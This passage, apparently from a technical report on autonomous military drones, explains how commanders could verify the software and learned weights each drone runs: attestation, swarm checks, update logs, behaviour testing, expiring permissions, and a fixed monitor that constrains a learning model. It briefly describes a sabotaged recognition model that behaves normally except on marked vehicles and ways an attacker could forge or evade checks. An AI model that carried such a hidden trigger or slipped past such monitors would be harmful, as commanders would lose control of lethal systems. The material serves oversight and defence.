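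A drone manifest like Uptane's could list the autopilot, recognition program, weights and target data separately, so headquarters would notice build 8 code running with build 7 target data. But each computer in Uptane signs its own report, so an attacker who controls a computer and its key can report any fingerprint for that computer.

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, links a car's software to its legal approval. A manufacturer can assign an identification number, called an RXSWIN, to the software that matters for one kind of approval. The X stands for the regulation concerned, so the number for steering, which falls under Regulation 79, is R79SWIN. Inspectors can read the number through a standard interface such as the diagnostic port. The manufacturer must issue a new number when a software change requires a new or extended approval. It must also keep a register of the software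 versions each number covers, with data for checking their integrity.

Two cars can have the same number but different software, because a software change that does not affect the approval does not require a new number. A commander could use such a number to check whether a drone's software is approved for a task, but not to predict whether two drones will behave alike.

### Attestation, step by step

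The fingerprint in an attestation is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing the last digit of one weight in a model changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical.

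If a drone's ordinary software hashed its own files, a tampered program could send the hash of the approved file instead. Measured start-up prevents this. Each stage of the software hashes the next stage and records the result before starting it, so a tampered program cannot keep its own hash out of the record. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the example of a device with three layers. A program in permanent memory measures the bootloader, which in turn measures and loads the core of the operating system. In a drone, the operating system would have to continue the chain by measuring the recognition program, its weights, the thresholds and the data files.

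Many devices keep these measurements in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. As Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, explain, software cannot write a chosen value into the chip's measurement registers. Apart from resetting a register, it can only extend it:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $d$ is the hash of the next file and $\|$ means that the chip joins the two strings end to end. After three stages that start from a register of zeros, the value is

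$$r = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, d_1) \,\|\, d_2) \,\|\, d_3).$$

One short value therefore depends on all three files and their order. A program that starts third cannot change what the earlier stages recorded about it.

The drone then has to deliver the value in a way that an intruder cannot imitate. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, describe the usual exchange. A checking computer generates a random number $N$ and sends it to the drone as a challenge. The drone's protected hardware signs the register value together with that number,

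$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(r, N),$$

using a key $k$ that ordinary software cannot read. The checking computer verifies the signature, confirms that the reply contains its own $N$, and compares $r$ with the reference values, the known fingerprints of approved software. Without the random number, an intruder could record a valid reply from an untouched drone, replace the drone's files and play the recording back at the next check.

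### Whom the commander has to trust

Birkholz and colleagues separate three roles in this exchange. The drone is the attester, which produces the evidence. The verifier is the computer that checks the evidence. The commander is the relying party, who uses the result to decide whether to send the drone. The commander therefore doesn't need a list of fingerprints, but has to trust whoever runs the verifier and supplies its reference values.

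In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the drone sends its evidence to a distant verifier, receives a signed result and later presents it to the commander's ground station. The station needs no link to headquarters at that moment, but the result may be out of date. In the background-check model, the ground station forwards the drone's evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer, which it will not get if jamming has cut the link. Using the ground station itself as the verifier seems the best choice near the front, but the station then needs a current list of reference values, which headquarters has to deliver over the same unreliable links as the software.

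The verifier also has to trust the hardware. Nothing in the drone measures the first program in the chain, so the manufacturer has to vouch for that program and for the protection of the signing key. Banks and colleagues point out that most attestation schemes also assume no attacker can physically handle the device, which is questionable for a weapon that may come down behind enemy lines. A verifier can limit the damage from a captured drone by trusting a list of keys from individual drones rather than every drone from one factory. The force can then remove a lost drone's key from the list. Birkholz and colleagues recommend narrowing trust in this way where others may obtain a device.

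A correct attestation can also mislead. It covers only the files included in the chain, so if the chain ends at the operating system, a new set of weights does not change the reply. A drone with two computers needs measurements from both, and *RFC 9334* provides for a lead attester that collects evidence from the other parts of a composite device and passes it on. A match also shows only that a drone holds the approved files, which may be faulty, as was the file CrowdStrike released in July 2024 that crashed Windows computers.

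Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Hsu and colleagues found a suitable security chip for $0.20 to $0.80 in batches of 4,000, not counting the cost of building it into a product. Yet drone makers have been slow to adopt such hardware. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) began with more than 25,000 search results but discusses only three attestation schemes as suited to drones. It still lists trusted hardware modules among the things drone designers need to consider.

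### Changes after start-up

Measurements at start-up show what software a drone loaded. After start-up, an attacker can still exploit a flaw in the running program to make it execute its own instructions in a harmful order, without changing any stored file. Two research groups have built attestation for drone software that addresses this kind of attack.

*DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme meant to let one drone trust data from another. When a drone sends its position to a neighbour, it adds a signed record of the execution path through the modules that calculated the position. The neighbour checks that this path is permitted. Attesting only the modules that handled the data keeps the work small enough for a drone's computer. The researchers built and evaluated the scheme in PX4, flight-control software for the Pixhawk controller, but studied large networks only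 in simulation. They also assume that sensor readings are accurate, so a position calculated from false satellite signals would pass the check.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, record the steps a drone's software takes throughout a mission. In a test flight, they counted more than 3.1 million steps to record per second in the ArduPilot copter software. Recording all of them with existing methods added 522 per cent to the computing load, enough to stop the drone from flying. Their system divides the program into isolated compartments and records in detail only what happens in the critical ones. When these included the code that keeps the copter level, the extra load was 10.7 per cent and every time-critical task met its deadline. If the radio link is poor, however, Wang and colleagues expect staff to collect the logs at the end of the mission. The logs can then help an investigator,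 but they come too late for the commander's decision to launch.

Neither method is well suited to detecting altered weights. A typical recognition network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever its weights are, so a retrained model can follow the same path through the program. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that change data without changing the path, because there was no general way to detect them at the time. Wang and colleagues' method can also track critical variables, but somebody has to select them in advance, and a network has millions of weights. A simpler method is to have protected code rehash the weights in memory at intervals. For a model of about 10 megabytes, that should take well under a second on a computer that can run it.

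### Attesting many devices

Hsu and colleagues measured about 0.53 seconds for one attestation on a small computer (a Raspberry Pi 4) with a security chip. The commander could therefore attest all eight drones one after another in about four seconds, plus transmission time. For 100,000 devices the same procedure would take almost 15 hours, so researchers have looked for ways to attest a whole swarm at once.

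SEDA, the first such scheme, dates from 2015. It arranges the devices in a tree, and each device combines the answers of the devices below it with its own and passes the result upward, so the verifier receives a single message from the top. Shrestha and colleagues say SEDA can handle up to a million devices, a figure that comes from simulation. *ERASMUS* (2017) points out that SEDA and two of its successors need the network to stay almost unchanged throughout the procedure. Drones in flight keep gaining and losing neighbours, which breaks the tree.

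Swarm schemes also differ in how much they tell the verifier. At one extreme, the verifier learns only whether the whole swarm is healthy, and at the other it gets the state of every device and a map of their connections. A single yes or no needs very little radio time, but it becomes less useful as the group grows. If each drone independently has a 95 per cent chance of matching an approved state, the chance that all eight match is

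$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66 ,$$

and for 100 drones it is about 0.6 per cent. Headquarters would almost always hear "no", without learning which drones to fix. A "yes" can mislead a commander too. If the force has approved three different models, "yes" means that every drone has one of the three, and the group may still be mixed. For choosing drones for a task, only the list will do.

Combining answers can also hide the source of an error. Hsu and colleagues combine the drones' authentication codes, which show that nobody altered a message, by exclusive-or: each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the codes have a 1 in that place. Take three very short codes:

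$$1010 \oplus 0110 \oplus 0011 = 1111 .$$

If the middle code arrives as 0111, the result is 1110. The verifier can calculate the correct result, so it detects the error, but any of the three codes could have caused it. It could repeat the check on half of the devices, then on half of the suspect half, and so on. That would find one faulty reply among eight drones in three more rounds. Hsu and colleagues suggest batch verification as a remedy.

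Some later schemes suit drones better. Shrestha and colleagues describe one by Ambrosin and colleagues for swarms that keep changing shape. Protected code on each drone checks the drone's software and timestamps the result. The drones exchange results until they agree on the state of the swarm, and a verifier can then query any uncompromised drone about all the others. *WISE* (Ammar, Washha and Crispo, 2018) reduces traffic in another way. Its verifier attests every device repeatedly to build a history, then selects only those most likely to be compromised. *WISE* was designed for networks that hardly move, such as those in smart buildings, and *Swarm-Net* (Kohli, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) reports that its average detection rate is only 62 per cent. Selection might work better for drift than for attacks, since headquarters often knows which drones missed the last update.

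Hsu and colleagues designed ESAU for owners who manage devices through a cloud service they do not fully trust. The service sends the challenges and checks the replies, but it cannot log in to a device without the owner's authorisation. The owner can verify that the service has not forged a device's status. A successful attestation also gives the owner and the device a new shared key, so an attacker has less opportunity to step in between the check and the use of the device.

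| Devices passing answers up | Levels needed for 100,000 devices | Simulated time for 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to each device above | 17 | 3.2 seconds |
| 4 to each device above | 10 | 2.1 seconds |
| 8 to each device above | 7 | 1.7 seconds |

Hsu and colleagues measured the half-second for one device on real hardware, but the times in the table come from a simulation that applies the measured delays to a Wi-Fi network and lets all devices on one level work in parallel. For a single chain of devices, they give 0.87 seconds for one level and 5.3 seconds for five. The five-level figure is longer than the simulated time for a tree of 17 levels, which casts some doubt on the times in the table. In their comparison, ESAU was slower than SEDA, WISE and another scheme called TRAIN because operations on the security chip take so long. They tested no drones and assumed a fixed network,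 such as one in a factory, with nobody blocking the messages.

Many protocols treat a device that does not answer as compromised, according to Banks and colleagues. In a jammed sector, that rule would mark uncompromised drones as compromised, so a commander's display needs a separate status for "no answer".

### When a legitimate change looks like an intrusion

All of these schemes compare a drone's files with known ones, which is a problem for software that learns. If a workshop fine-tunes a model on last week's footage, nearly every weight changes slightly and the hash changes completely. The verifier cannot tell from the hash how large the change was, or whether the new weights are a careful improvement or an enemy's replacement.

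The consequences of a failed match depend on how the force responds to it. A security chip can seal a secret so that it is available only while the registers hold a given value. If a designer sealed the key that decrypts the recognition model, a drone with unapproved software could not recognise targets. But if a workshop changed the weights and forgot to reseal the key, the force's own drone would also be unable to recognise targets.

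Freezing the weights lets headquarters keep one reference value for each model and processor type, and any other value means something is wrong. But the force gives up local retraining, and with it the quick response to new camouflage that makes learned software attractive. Freezing suits a weapon whose targets change slowly, and it could also be a temporary measure before an operation in which many drones have to act together.

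Alternatively, the force can sign each approved state. After the workshop has tested a new model, the responsible person approves it and signs a statement containing the hash of the weights, a name for the new state, the earlier state it came from and the type of processor it suits. The verifier accepts any weights that come with a valid statement from an authorised signer. The draft standard *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) allows this, since reference values may come from a device's owner or distributor as well as its manufacturer.

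The drone can carry the signed statement. A ground station then needs only the workshop's public key to check a model it has never seen, even with no link to headquarters. Without signed statements, the list of approved states would grow quickly. If three companies each approve four models a day and compile each one for two types of processor, they produce 24 new fingerprints a day, or 720 in a month.

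Signing works only if the workshop keeps its key secret. Anyone who steals the key can approve any model, so each key should cover only certain drones and expire after a short time. An old signature also remains valid after the force has withdrawn the model, for example because of a security fault. The verifier therefore needs a list of withdrawn models or a minimum version number, and this information has to reach the ground station. A signature shows only that somebody approved the model, so its value depends on how well the model was tested before signing.

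In-field learning needs something else, because nobody approves the weights after each update. The drone could keep a signed log. Protected code would hash the weights after every update and chain the results, much as the security chip does at start-up:

$$\ell_n = H(\ell_{n-1} \,\|\, H(w_n)).$$

Here $w_n$ are the weights after update $n$ and $\ell_n$ is the latest entry in the log. If the chip signs $\ell_n$, nobody can later remove or alter an earlier entry without the change showing. The log needs only 32 bytes per hash. Also saving the weights after each update would take about a gigabyte for 100 updates of a 10.7-megabyte model.

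With the log, an investigator can establish that a saved copy of the weights is the one the drone used after update 40. A commander can see that the drone began with approved weights and has updated them 40 times since. The log doesn't show either of them whether any of those updates made the drone worse at telling a truck from a tank. Of the three methods, only the log can follow continuous learning, but it gives the commander the least basis for predicting how the drone will behave.

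Limits on what the drone may learn would make the log more useful. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can use reference values in any sort of comparison, not only an exact match. If a drone could adjust only its attack threshold, the verifier could accept any value between 0.75 and 0.85 and still require an exact match for the code and weights. A similar limit on how far the weights may move is easy to state but less informative, because a small change in the weights can reverse the drone's decision about an object near the threshold.

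The verifier should at least receive a separate hash for each part of the configuration, so that a retrained drone appears as "approved code, approved maps, unfamiliar weights" instead of failing the whole check. Kohli and colleagues replace exact hashes with a program that learns what the working memory of small devices normally looks like and flags deviations. On physical networks of four and six devices, it accepted 99.96 per cent of authentic firmware and detected all the anomalous firmware they tried. It needs no copy of the firmware, which would help when a supplier won't share one. They did not test it on drones, though, and a method that tolerates normal variation might also overlook a slightly altered model.

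### Testing behaviour

Testing is the only direct evidence of what a drone does, and it works even if nobody has a reference value for the drone's weights. The crew shows the drone a set of cases and compares its answers with the approved baseline's. They have to trust the people who chose the cases and recorded the baseline's answers. The main risk is that the drone differs from the baseline only in cases the crew did not try.

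Suppose the drone and its baseline differ on a fraction $f$ of the cases it will meet. The chance that $n$ random cases include at least one difference is $1-(1-f)^n$, as with canary drones in a staged release. To make that chance at least 95 per cent, the crew needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} .$$

| Share of cases on which the drone differs | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
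|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a difference that affects a fraction $f$ of cases, the crew needs to run roughly $3/f$ test cases. A drone that passes all 149 cases may still hold different software, because passing means only that a difference on 2 per cent or more of cases would probably have shown up. This conclusion is weaker when the crew tests several drones. If all eight drones differed from their baselines on 2 per cent of cases and each went through 149, the chance that at least one would pass every case would be about one in three.

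Whether 2,995 cases are too many depends on how the crew presents them. Feeding that many stored pictures into the drone's computer at ten per second takes five minutes. Flying the drone past real vehicles, at five minutes per pass, takes more than 12 hours for even 149 cases. But stored pictures bypass the camera, so they cannot reveal a misaligned lens or a wrong calibration file. A sensible compromise is to run many stored pictures and then make a few flights to check the sensors.

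Choosing the test cases well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose fog accounts for one case in ten, and the whole 2 per cent difference occurs there. The drone then differs on 20 per cent of foggy cases, so 14 foggy cases give the same 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A test set with no foggy cases will miss it, however large the set is.

The crew can also compare scores instead of decisions. Two sets of weights may both classify a picture as a tank but score it at 0.913 and 0.887. If the crew can see the scores, a handful of pictures is usually enough to detect unexpected weights, though not to show whether the difference matters. The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between processors. It also relies on the drone's software to report the true scores, which a tampered program might not do.

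Random tests are weakest against sabotage. An enemy can replace a model with one that behaves normally except on vehicles with a particular mark on the roof, which a random test set would almost certainly not include. Attestation would catch the replacement, because any change to the weights changes the hash. It can also spare the crew most of the testing. If headquarters runs 2,995 cases on one copy of build 8, the results for the model apply to every drone whose attestation matches build 8, as long as the drones have the same type of processor and camera. The crew then only has to test what differs from drone to drone, such as calibration.

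### What the commander's display could show

Suppose the commander's ground station challenges the eight drones in contact and receives a valid reply from each. The station has the reference values for builds 7 and 8, the public key of the local workshop, and the results of a test in which each known model had to find 60 trucks in fog.

| Drone | Own report | Attestation | Who approved the weights | Trucks found in fog |
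|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | build 8 | build 8 in every part | headquarters | 51 of 60 |
| 4 | build 8 | build 8, but with target data from build 7 | headquarters | combination not tested |
| 5 | build 7 | build 7 in every part | headquarters | 54 of 60 |
| 6, 7 | build 7, retrained | build 7 with signed local weights | workshop | 56 of 60 |
| 8 | build 7, retrained | build 7 with unknown weights | no signature found | not tested |

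According to the drones' own reports, four of them belong in the group with build 8. Attestation shows that only three do, because part of the update failed on drone 4. It also shows that drone 8 differs from the other two retrained drones, although all three had looked the same. A single yes-or-no answer for the group would have been "no", without identifying which drones differed.

"Unknown" should not appear in red as if it meant "compromised". The most likely explanation for drone 8 may be that the workshop installed a model before anyone had signed it. The crew can send the hash to the workshop and ask whether it belongs to a model that passed the tests there. If nobody recognises it, the crew can reinstall an approved model. Drone 4 needs only the target data from build 8.

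The display should also show the time of each check, because a result may no longer be true after the drone goes out of contact. For a task on a foggy morning, the commander might prefer drones 6 and 7 to those with the newer build. If the task needs four drones that follow the same rules, the crew has to repair drone 4 before launch.

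## What can be known about a unit out of contact

An attestation describes a drone's configuration at one moment. Once the drone has flown into a jammed sector, the commander's display can show only the configuration found at the last check and how long ago that was. The freshness of a statement about a drone's configuration is how recently the statement was true, and the age of the check alone is a poor guide to it. Some drones can change their software in flight and others cannot, so a check from yesterday may still be right while one from ten minutes ago is already wrong.

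### What the design allows

The commander has to distinguish what a drone was running at last contact from what it is running now. Records and attestations establish the last verified configuration. The drone's design and the files it can access determine what it could have changed to since. The commander can know what it is running now only if there is just one possibility.

| Design of the drone | What it could be running after contact ends |
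|---|---|
| Frozen weights; only a crew on the ground can install software | the last verified configuration |
| Frozen weights; the drone can install a package it has already downloaded | the last verified configuration or the downloaded one |
| Frozen weights; the drone accepts packages from any friendly station | any version released since the last check |
| In-field learning | a range that widens with every update |

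If a unit's weights are frozen and nothing is installed in flight, its last verified state still holds after two hours or two weeks, barring faults and tampering. Neither is likely on a short flight that ends on schedule. If a drone has spent a night in a field, somebody may have opened it, so the crew should treat it as unverified until the next attestation. Andreas Hellander of Scaleout told TechRadar that batteries, weather and maintenance often limit endurance more than AI software does. The uncertainty therefore usually lasts hours for small aircraft, but it can last much longer for boats, ground vehicles and drones that wait on the ground.

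In-field learning is different because ordinary use changes the configuration. Suppose each encounter can move a drone's attack threshold by at most 0.01 in either direction. After $n$ encounters, a threshold that began at 0.70 lies somewhere in

$$0.70 \pm 0.01\,n .$$

The threshold could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75 after five encounters, and from 0.50 to 0.90 after twenty. If upward and downward steps were equally likely and independent, the typical spread after $n$ encounters would be only $0.01\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.045 after twenty. But a run of similar decoys would push the threshold the same way every time. The commander doesn't know $n$ either, since it depends on what the drone has met.

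### Four possible fleets

Four of the commander's twelve drones, numbered 9 to 12, are out of contact. All four last reported build 7. Drones 9 and 10 had downloaded build 8 but never confirmed installing it, and drones 11 and 12 have no download on record. Attestation has established what is installed on the other eight. If each installation either succeeds completely or leaves build 7 in place, drones 9 and 10 could each have either build, so the fleet has $2 \times 2 = 4$ possible configurations.

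| Drone 9 | Drone 10 | Chance if each installation succeeds 90% of the time, independently | Chance if one cause decides both |
|---|---|---|---|
| build 8 | build 8 | 81% | 90% |
| build 8 | build 7 | 9% | 0 |
| build 7 | build 8 | 9% | 0 |
| build 7 | build 7 | 1% | 10% |

The last column covers cases such as a damaged package that fails on every drone. The 90 per cent is invented, but with that figure and independent installations, the configuration in the last reports is the least likely of the four.

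The number of possible fleet configurations doubles with each unconfirmed installation, so ten would give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If an installation could also stop halfway, as happened on drone 4, drones 9 and 10 alone would give nine possibilities. If drones 11 and 12 could fetch build 8 from a neighbouring unit's station, the original four possibilities would become sixteen. A strict design rule can reduce the number. If only a ground crew can install software, and drones 9 and 10 were already in the air when they last reported build 7, they are still running build 7 and only one configuration remains.

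### Three ways to plan

The commander cannot send new orders to drones 9 and 10, but still has to decide what to rely on them for and whether friendly vehicles may pass beneath them.

One policy is to assume that each drone still runs the build it last reported. This is easy, and for some tasks an error hardly matters. A commander who assumes the wrong build would, on the figures from the invented fog test, expect the drones to find 90 per cent of trucks when they will find 85. The assumption is much worse when the drones share targets, because builds 7 and 8 have incompatible rules for deciding which drone attacks. In two of the four possible fleets, one drone runs build 7 and the other runs build 8, so both might attack the same target, or neither might.

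A commander who doesn't know which build a drone is running can avoid surprises by planning for the worst one it might have, but which build is worst depends on the danger. Suppose headquarters issued build 8 because build 7 sometimes mistook tractors for armoured vehicles, which endangered nearby farmers, but build 8 is worse at finding trucks in fog. A cautious plan has to allow for both faults, even though no single drone has both. When drones share a task, the planner must also consider the worst combination of builds, which may be a mixture of two that each work well on their own.

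The commander can instead withhold from a unit any task on which the versions it might be running differ. The commander might, for example, rely on drones 9 and 10 to watch an open road at noon but not to divide targets between them. Headquarters holds copies of both builds, so it can work out in advance which tasks to withhold. Differences can add up across possible versions, as they do over successive updates. If each of ten other possible versions disagrees with the last verified one on 2 per cent of cases, as much as 20 per cent of cases could be in doubt.

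The best policy depends on the consequences of a mistake. Assuming that a unit still runs the version it last reported seems defensible when the design rules out a change, or when the versions barely differ on the task. Worst-case planning suits questions of quantity, such as how many drones to send. If a difference between versions could kill people, withholding the task is safer. For a drone that learns in the field, neither worst-case planning nor withholding the task works without some limit on the learning, because headquarters has no list of versions to compare.

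### Why more messages do not settle a joint switch

A better exchange of messages can often remove the uncertainty about an ordinary update. If drone 9 installs build 8 and one confirmation reaches headquarters, headquarters knows that the installation succeeded. The uncertainty is harder to remove when two sides must either both change or both stay as they are. For instance, a new ground station might use command codes that build 7 misreads, while build 8 misreads the old codes.

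The computer scientist Jim Gray described the underlying problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no prior plan, and their only link is a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B now needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must send another message, and so on.

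*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) contains a short proof that no number of messages can guarantee coordinated action between two sides if any message might be lost. Suppose a procedure guarantees that both sides act or neither does, and that neither acts if no messages are delivered. Among the cases in which both act, take one with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message acts without knowing whether it arrived, and so would have acted even if it had been lost. The receiver would then have to act without it too, or one side would be acting alone. Both sides would therefore act with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice of a case with the fewest. Under any such procedure, then, neither side ever acts.

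Their explanation turns on common knowledge. In their usage, a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with the machine's own record of events. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone in the group knows $\varphi$". Common knowledge requires every level of

$$E\varphi,\quad E(E\varphi),\quad E(E(E\varphi)),\ \dots$$

so everyone knows that everyone knows it, without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level, and a guaranteed joint action needs all of them. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can fail arbitrarily, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so with no messages at all. Relaxing the timing doesn't help. No procedure can guarantee even that if one side acts, the other will do so eventually.

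Headquarters can still make a joint switch very likely. It could decide to change its codes at noon whatever happens and send the order ten times. If each copy had an independent 60 per cent chance of arriving, the drone would miss all ten about once in 10,000 attempts. Under steady jamming the copies would fail together, so this calculation would not hold. It is often better to avoid the need for a joint switch by having the ground station accept both sets of codes until every drone has confirmed the new build.

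### Timed switches and recalls

If the crew loads build 8 beside build 7 before launch, checks both, and sets every drone to switch at noon, the switch needs no messages. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to sides that start without a plan and would do nothing if they received no messages. Halpern and Moses note that with a shared clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

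A real clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so two such clocks could be about 3.5 seconds apart after a day without correction. During a switch, the group may run a mix of old and new configurations for that long. Databases have a similar gap when different sites record a transaction at slightly different times, and Halpern and Moses call it a "window of vulnerability". A few seconds will usually be tolerable for drones, provided they don't start an attack during the switch.

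Timed activation cannot deliver a package to a drone that left without one. Headquarters also cannot know from the schedule alone whether a drone's installation failed at noon and the drone returned to build 7. And if headquarters discovers at eleven that build 8 is faulty, it has to reach every drone over the same unreliable links before noon to cancel the switch.

Recalling a faulty version is easier than a joint switch in that a drone that stops attacking as soon as it receives the recall does not need to know whether headquarters got its acknowledgement. Headquarters needs only one acknowledgement before it sends a convoy through the area. The recall becomes as hard as a joint switch if the drone may stand down only when the convoy is certain to move, perhaps because the road would otherwise be unguarded.

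If headquarters recalls a drone and gets no acknowledgement, it cannot tell whether the recall, the reply or the drone itself was lost. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, Gray described two computers that lose their connection. Each assumes the other is down and carries on alone, and their records diverge. Similarly, if the commander assumes drone 9 is lost and sends drone 5 to cover the same road, both may hunt the same truck, perhaps under different rules.

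### Measurements a unit delivers later

A check at launch is the simplest remedy, and it may be all the commander needs for a drone that cannot change in flight. The crew attests the drone after its last update, restart and change of settings, because an earlier check would miss later changes. Protected code then blocks any installation until the drone lands.

For longer absences, a drone can keep measuring itself. *ERASMUS* proposes that a device record its own state on a schedule and hand over the results when somebody next collects them. Each record is

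$$M_t = \langle\, t,\; H(m_t),\; \text{MAC}_K(t, H(m_t)) \,\rangle ,$$

where $m_t$ is the content of the memory at time $t$, $H$ produces its fingerprint, and MAC is an authentication code that only a holder of the secret key $K$ can compute. Only protected code on the device can use $K$. An intruder could delete or alter the stored records but could not forge good ones, and a gap or a bad code would itself reveal the interference.

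If a device measures itself every $T_M$ minutes, its newest record is between 0 and $T_M$ minutes old at collection, and $T_M/2$ on average. The device overwrites its oldest records when storage is full, so if it has room for $n$ records, someone must collect them at least every $n\,T_M$ minutes to avoid losing any. A drone that measures itself every ten minutes and stores 72 records covers twelve hours. If it returns after fifteen hours, it has overwritten the records from the first three.

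Measurements also miss changes that are made and undone between them. If something alters the drone's software for four minutes at a random time, measuring every ten minutes has a 40 per cent chance of recording it. An intruder who knows the schedule can undo the change before each measurement, so *ERASMUS* suggests irregular intervals that only protected code can calculate. The clock also needs protection, because otherwise an intruder could delete a record of the change, restore the software, turn the clock back, and let the device make a clean record for the same time.

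On a one-gigahertz development board, measuring 10 megabytes took about 0.29 seconds, and preparing and sending stored records took about 0.015 milliseconds. Those are short times for a recognition computer. But on a tiny 8-megahertz controller, measuring 10 kilobytes took seven seconds, which is far too long to interrupt a drone's motors. The device can postpone a measurement when it has urgent work, but then an intruder can pretend that urgent work interrupted every measurement. Drones in a group can take turns so that only a few are measuring at once.

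Like other logs, these records help an investigator afterwards, but they don't help the commander while the drone is away unless another unit can carry them back.

### News from units that meet

Drones that pass within range of one another can exchange the information they hold, and the first to regain contact can report for the others. Only some schemes for checking a group allow this. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) classifies such schemes by how much the connections between devices may change during a check. Those it calls "dynamic" tolerate limited change but are unsuitable where devices may lose contact completely. "Highly dynamic" schemes can handle disrupted networks and moving drones, but their keys and routes are more complicated to manage.

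Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *PADS*, explain how their scheme for changing swarms passes results along. All devices check themselves at a set time, and each keeps a table with two bits for every member of the group, which makes 24 bits for twelve drones. When devices meet, each updates its table by the rule

$$x_i \leftarrow \min(x_i,\, x_j)$$

for every neighbour $j$, taking the smaller value in each entry. As long as "unknown" has the largest value, any actual result replaces it. News of drone 9 can therefore reach the commander through drone 5, even if drone 9 never comes back into range.

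A device not reached during the check counts as unknown, since it may be switched off, out of range, or withholding a bad result. Ambrosin and colleagues use two bits per device to record only whether its software is correct. Two bits can hold four values, so a force could use them for "build 7", "build 8", "other" and "unknown". The commander would then know which of the four possible fleets was the real one at the set time.

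The scheme was evaluated in simulation, with jamming and physical attacks out of scope. The tested version gives all devices one shared secret key, so an enemy who extracted it from a captured drone could forge reports for the whole group. Individual keys would limit the damage but take more computing. Exchanges between drones also need their own radio link, which a nearby jammer could cut.

### Permissions that expire

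A recall fails when silence means "carry on". Headquarters can reverse this by giving each drone a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it. If every permission lasts $L$ minutes and the drones' clocks are wrong by at most $\delta$, then once headquarters stops renewing at time $t$, no properly working drone still has permission after

$$t + L + \delta .$$

If permission to attack expires after 30 minutes, a convoy can wait slightly longer than that and then move, even if no drone has acknowledged the recall. The drones may still have the faulty version installed, but it can no longer start an attack.

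The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing and training that give sufficient confidence that weapons will complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive does not tie permission to a software version, but a force could, for example by having permission to use build 7 expire at a set hour.

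Permissions that expire give the enemy a reason to jam. Suppose a drone tries to renew every five minutes and each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. A 30-minute permission lapses only if six attempts in a row fail, which has a probability of about 1.6 per cent. For a 60-minute permission, the probability is about 0.02 per cent. But a jammer that stays on for half an hour ends every 30-minute permission within its range. It would disarm drones that forces made autonomous so they could keep working through jamming. Longer permissions weaken the incentive to jam but make every recall slower.

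The usual reply is that a drone without permission to attack can still be useful. Hellander told TechRadar that a drone that loses its link follows a failsafe approved beforehand and, depending on the mission, may continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land. Each option has a drawback. A returning drone may lead the enemy to its launch site, one that holds its position uses up its battery, and the enemy may capture one that lands. Continuing a limited task usually has the smallest drawback. The drone might finish an attack on a target that a person had already chosen, or keep watching a road, but it would not select new targets.

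Fallback reduces the reward for jamming but doesn't remove it, because the enemy still gains time without new attacks. Designers can reduce the reward further by letting only some permissions expire. Units could then continue the tasks that every possible version performs alike and stop the rest. A 30-minute limit would never take effect on a munition with 20 minutes of battery. The fallback must also be the same in every version. If one workshop has changed what its drones do when they lose their signal, a jammed group may split up, with some drones landing and others flying home.

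### A monitor that does not learn

A separate program can enforce limits even when nobody knows what the learned model has become. Before the drone acts, this run-time monitor checks the proposed action against fixed rules, such as a permitted area, an expiry time and a minimum distance from friendly positions:

$$a_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ is within the limits} \\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

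The model can change after every encounter, but the monitor's code is frozen. If the monitor runs on protected hardware that the learning software cannot alter, its last attestation remains valid for the whole flight. The commander can then expect the drone not to attack outside a certain valley or after three o'clock, even without being able to predict which truck it will choose.

A monitor can also limit the learning itself. If it blocks any attack threshold outside the range 0.65 to 0.80, uncertainty about the threshold cannot grow beyond that range, however many encounters the drone has had.

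Fixed rules work only for things the monitor can measure reliably. It can check a position, though a false satellite signal may give it the wrong one. To check whether a vehicle is an ambulance, it would need a trained model, which would make errors of its own. Rules that are sensible in one setting can also be dangerous in another, as the minimum-distance rule was for the US Navy's drone boat under tow.

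## What a commander must know to answer for a unit

Attestations, logs and a fixed monitor can give a commander a good deal of information about a unit, but they don't settle how much of it the commander needs to answer for what the unit does. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Scherer (2016) argues that this question is harder to settle for weapons that learn from experience, because knowing the model is no longer enough.

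### The house in Sana'a

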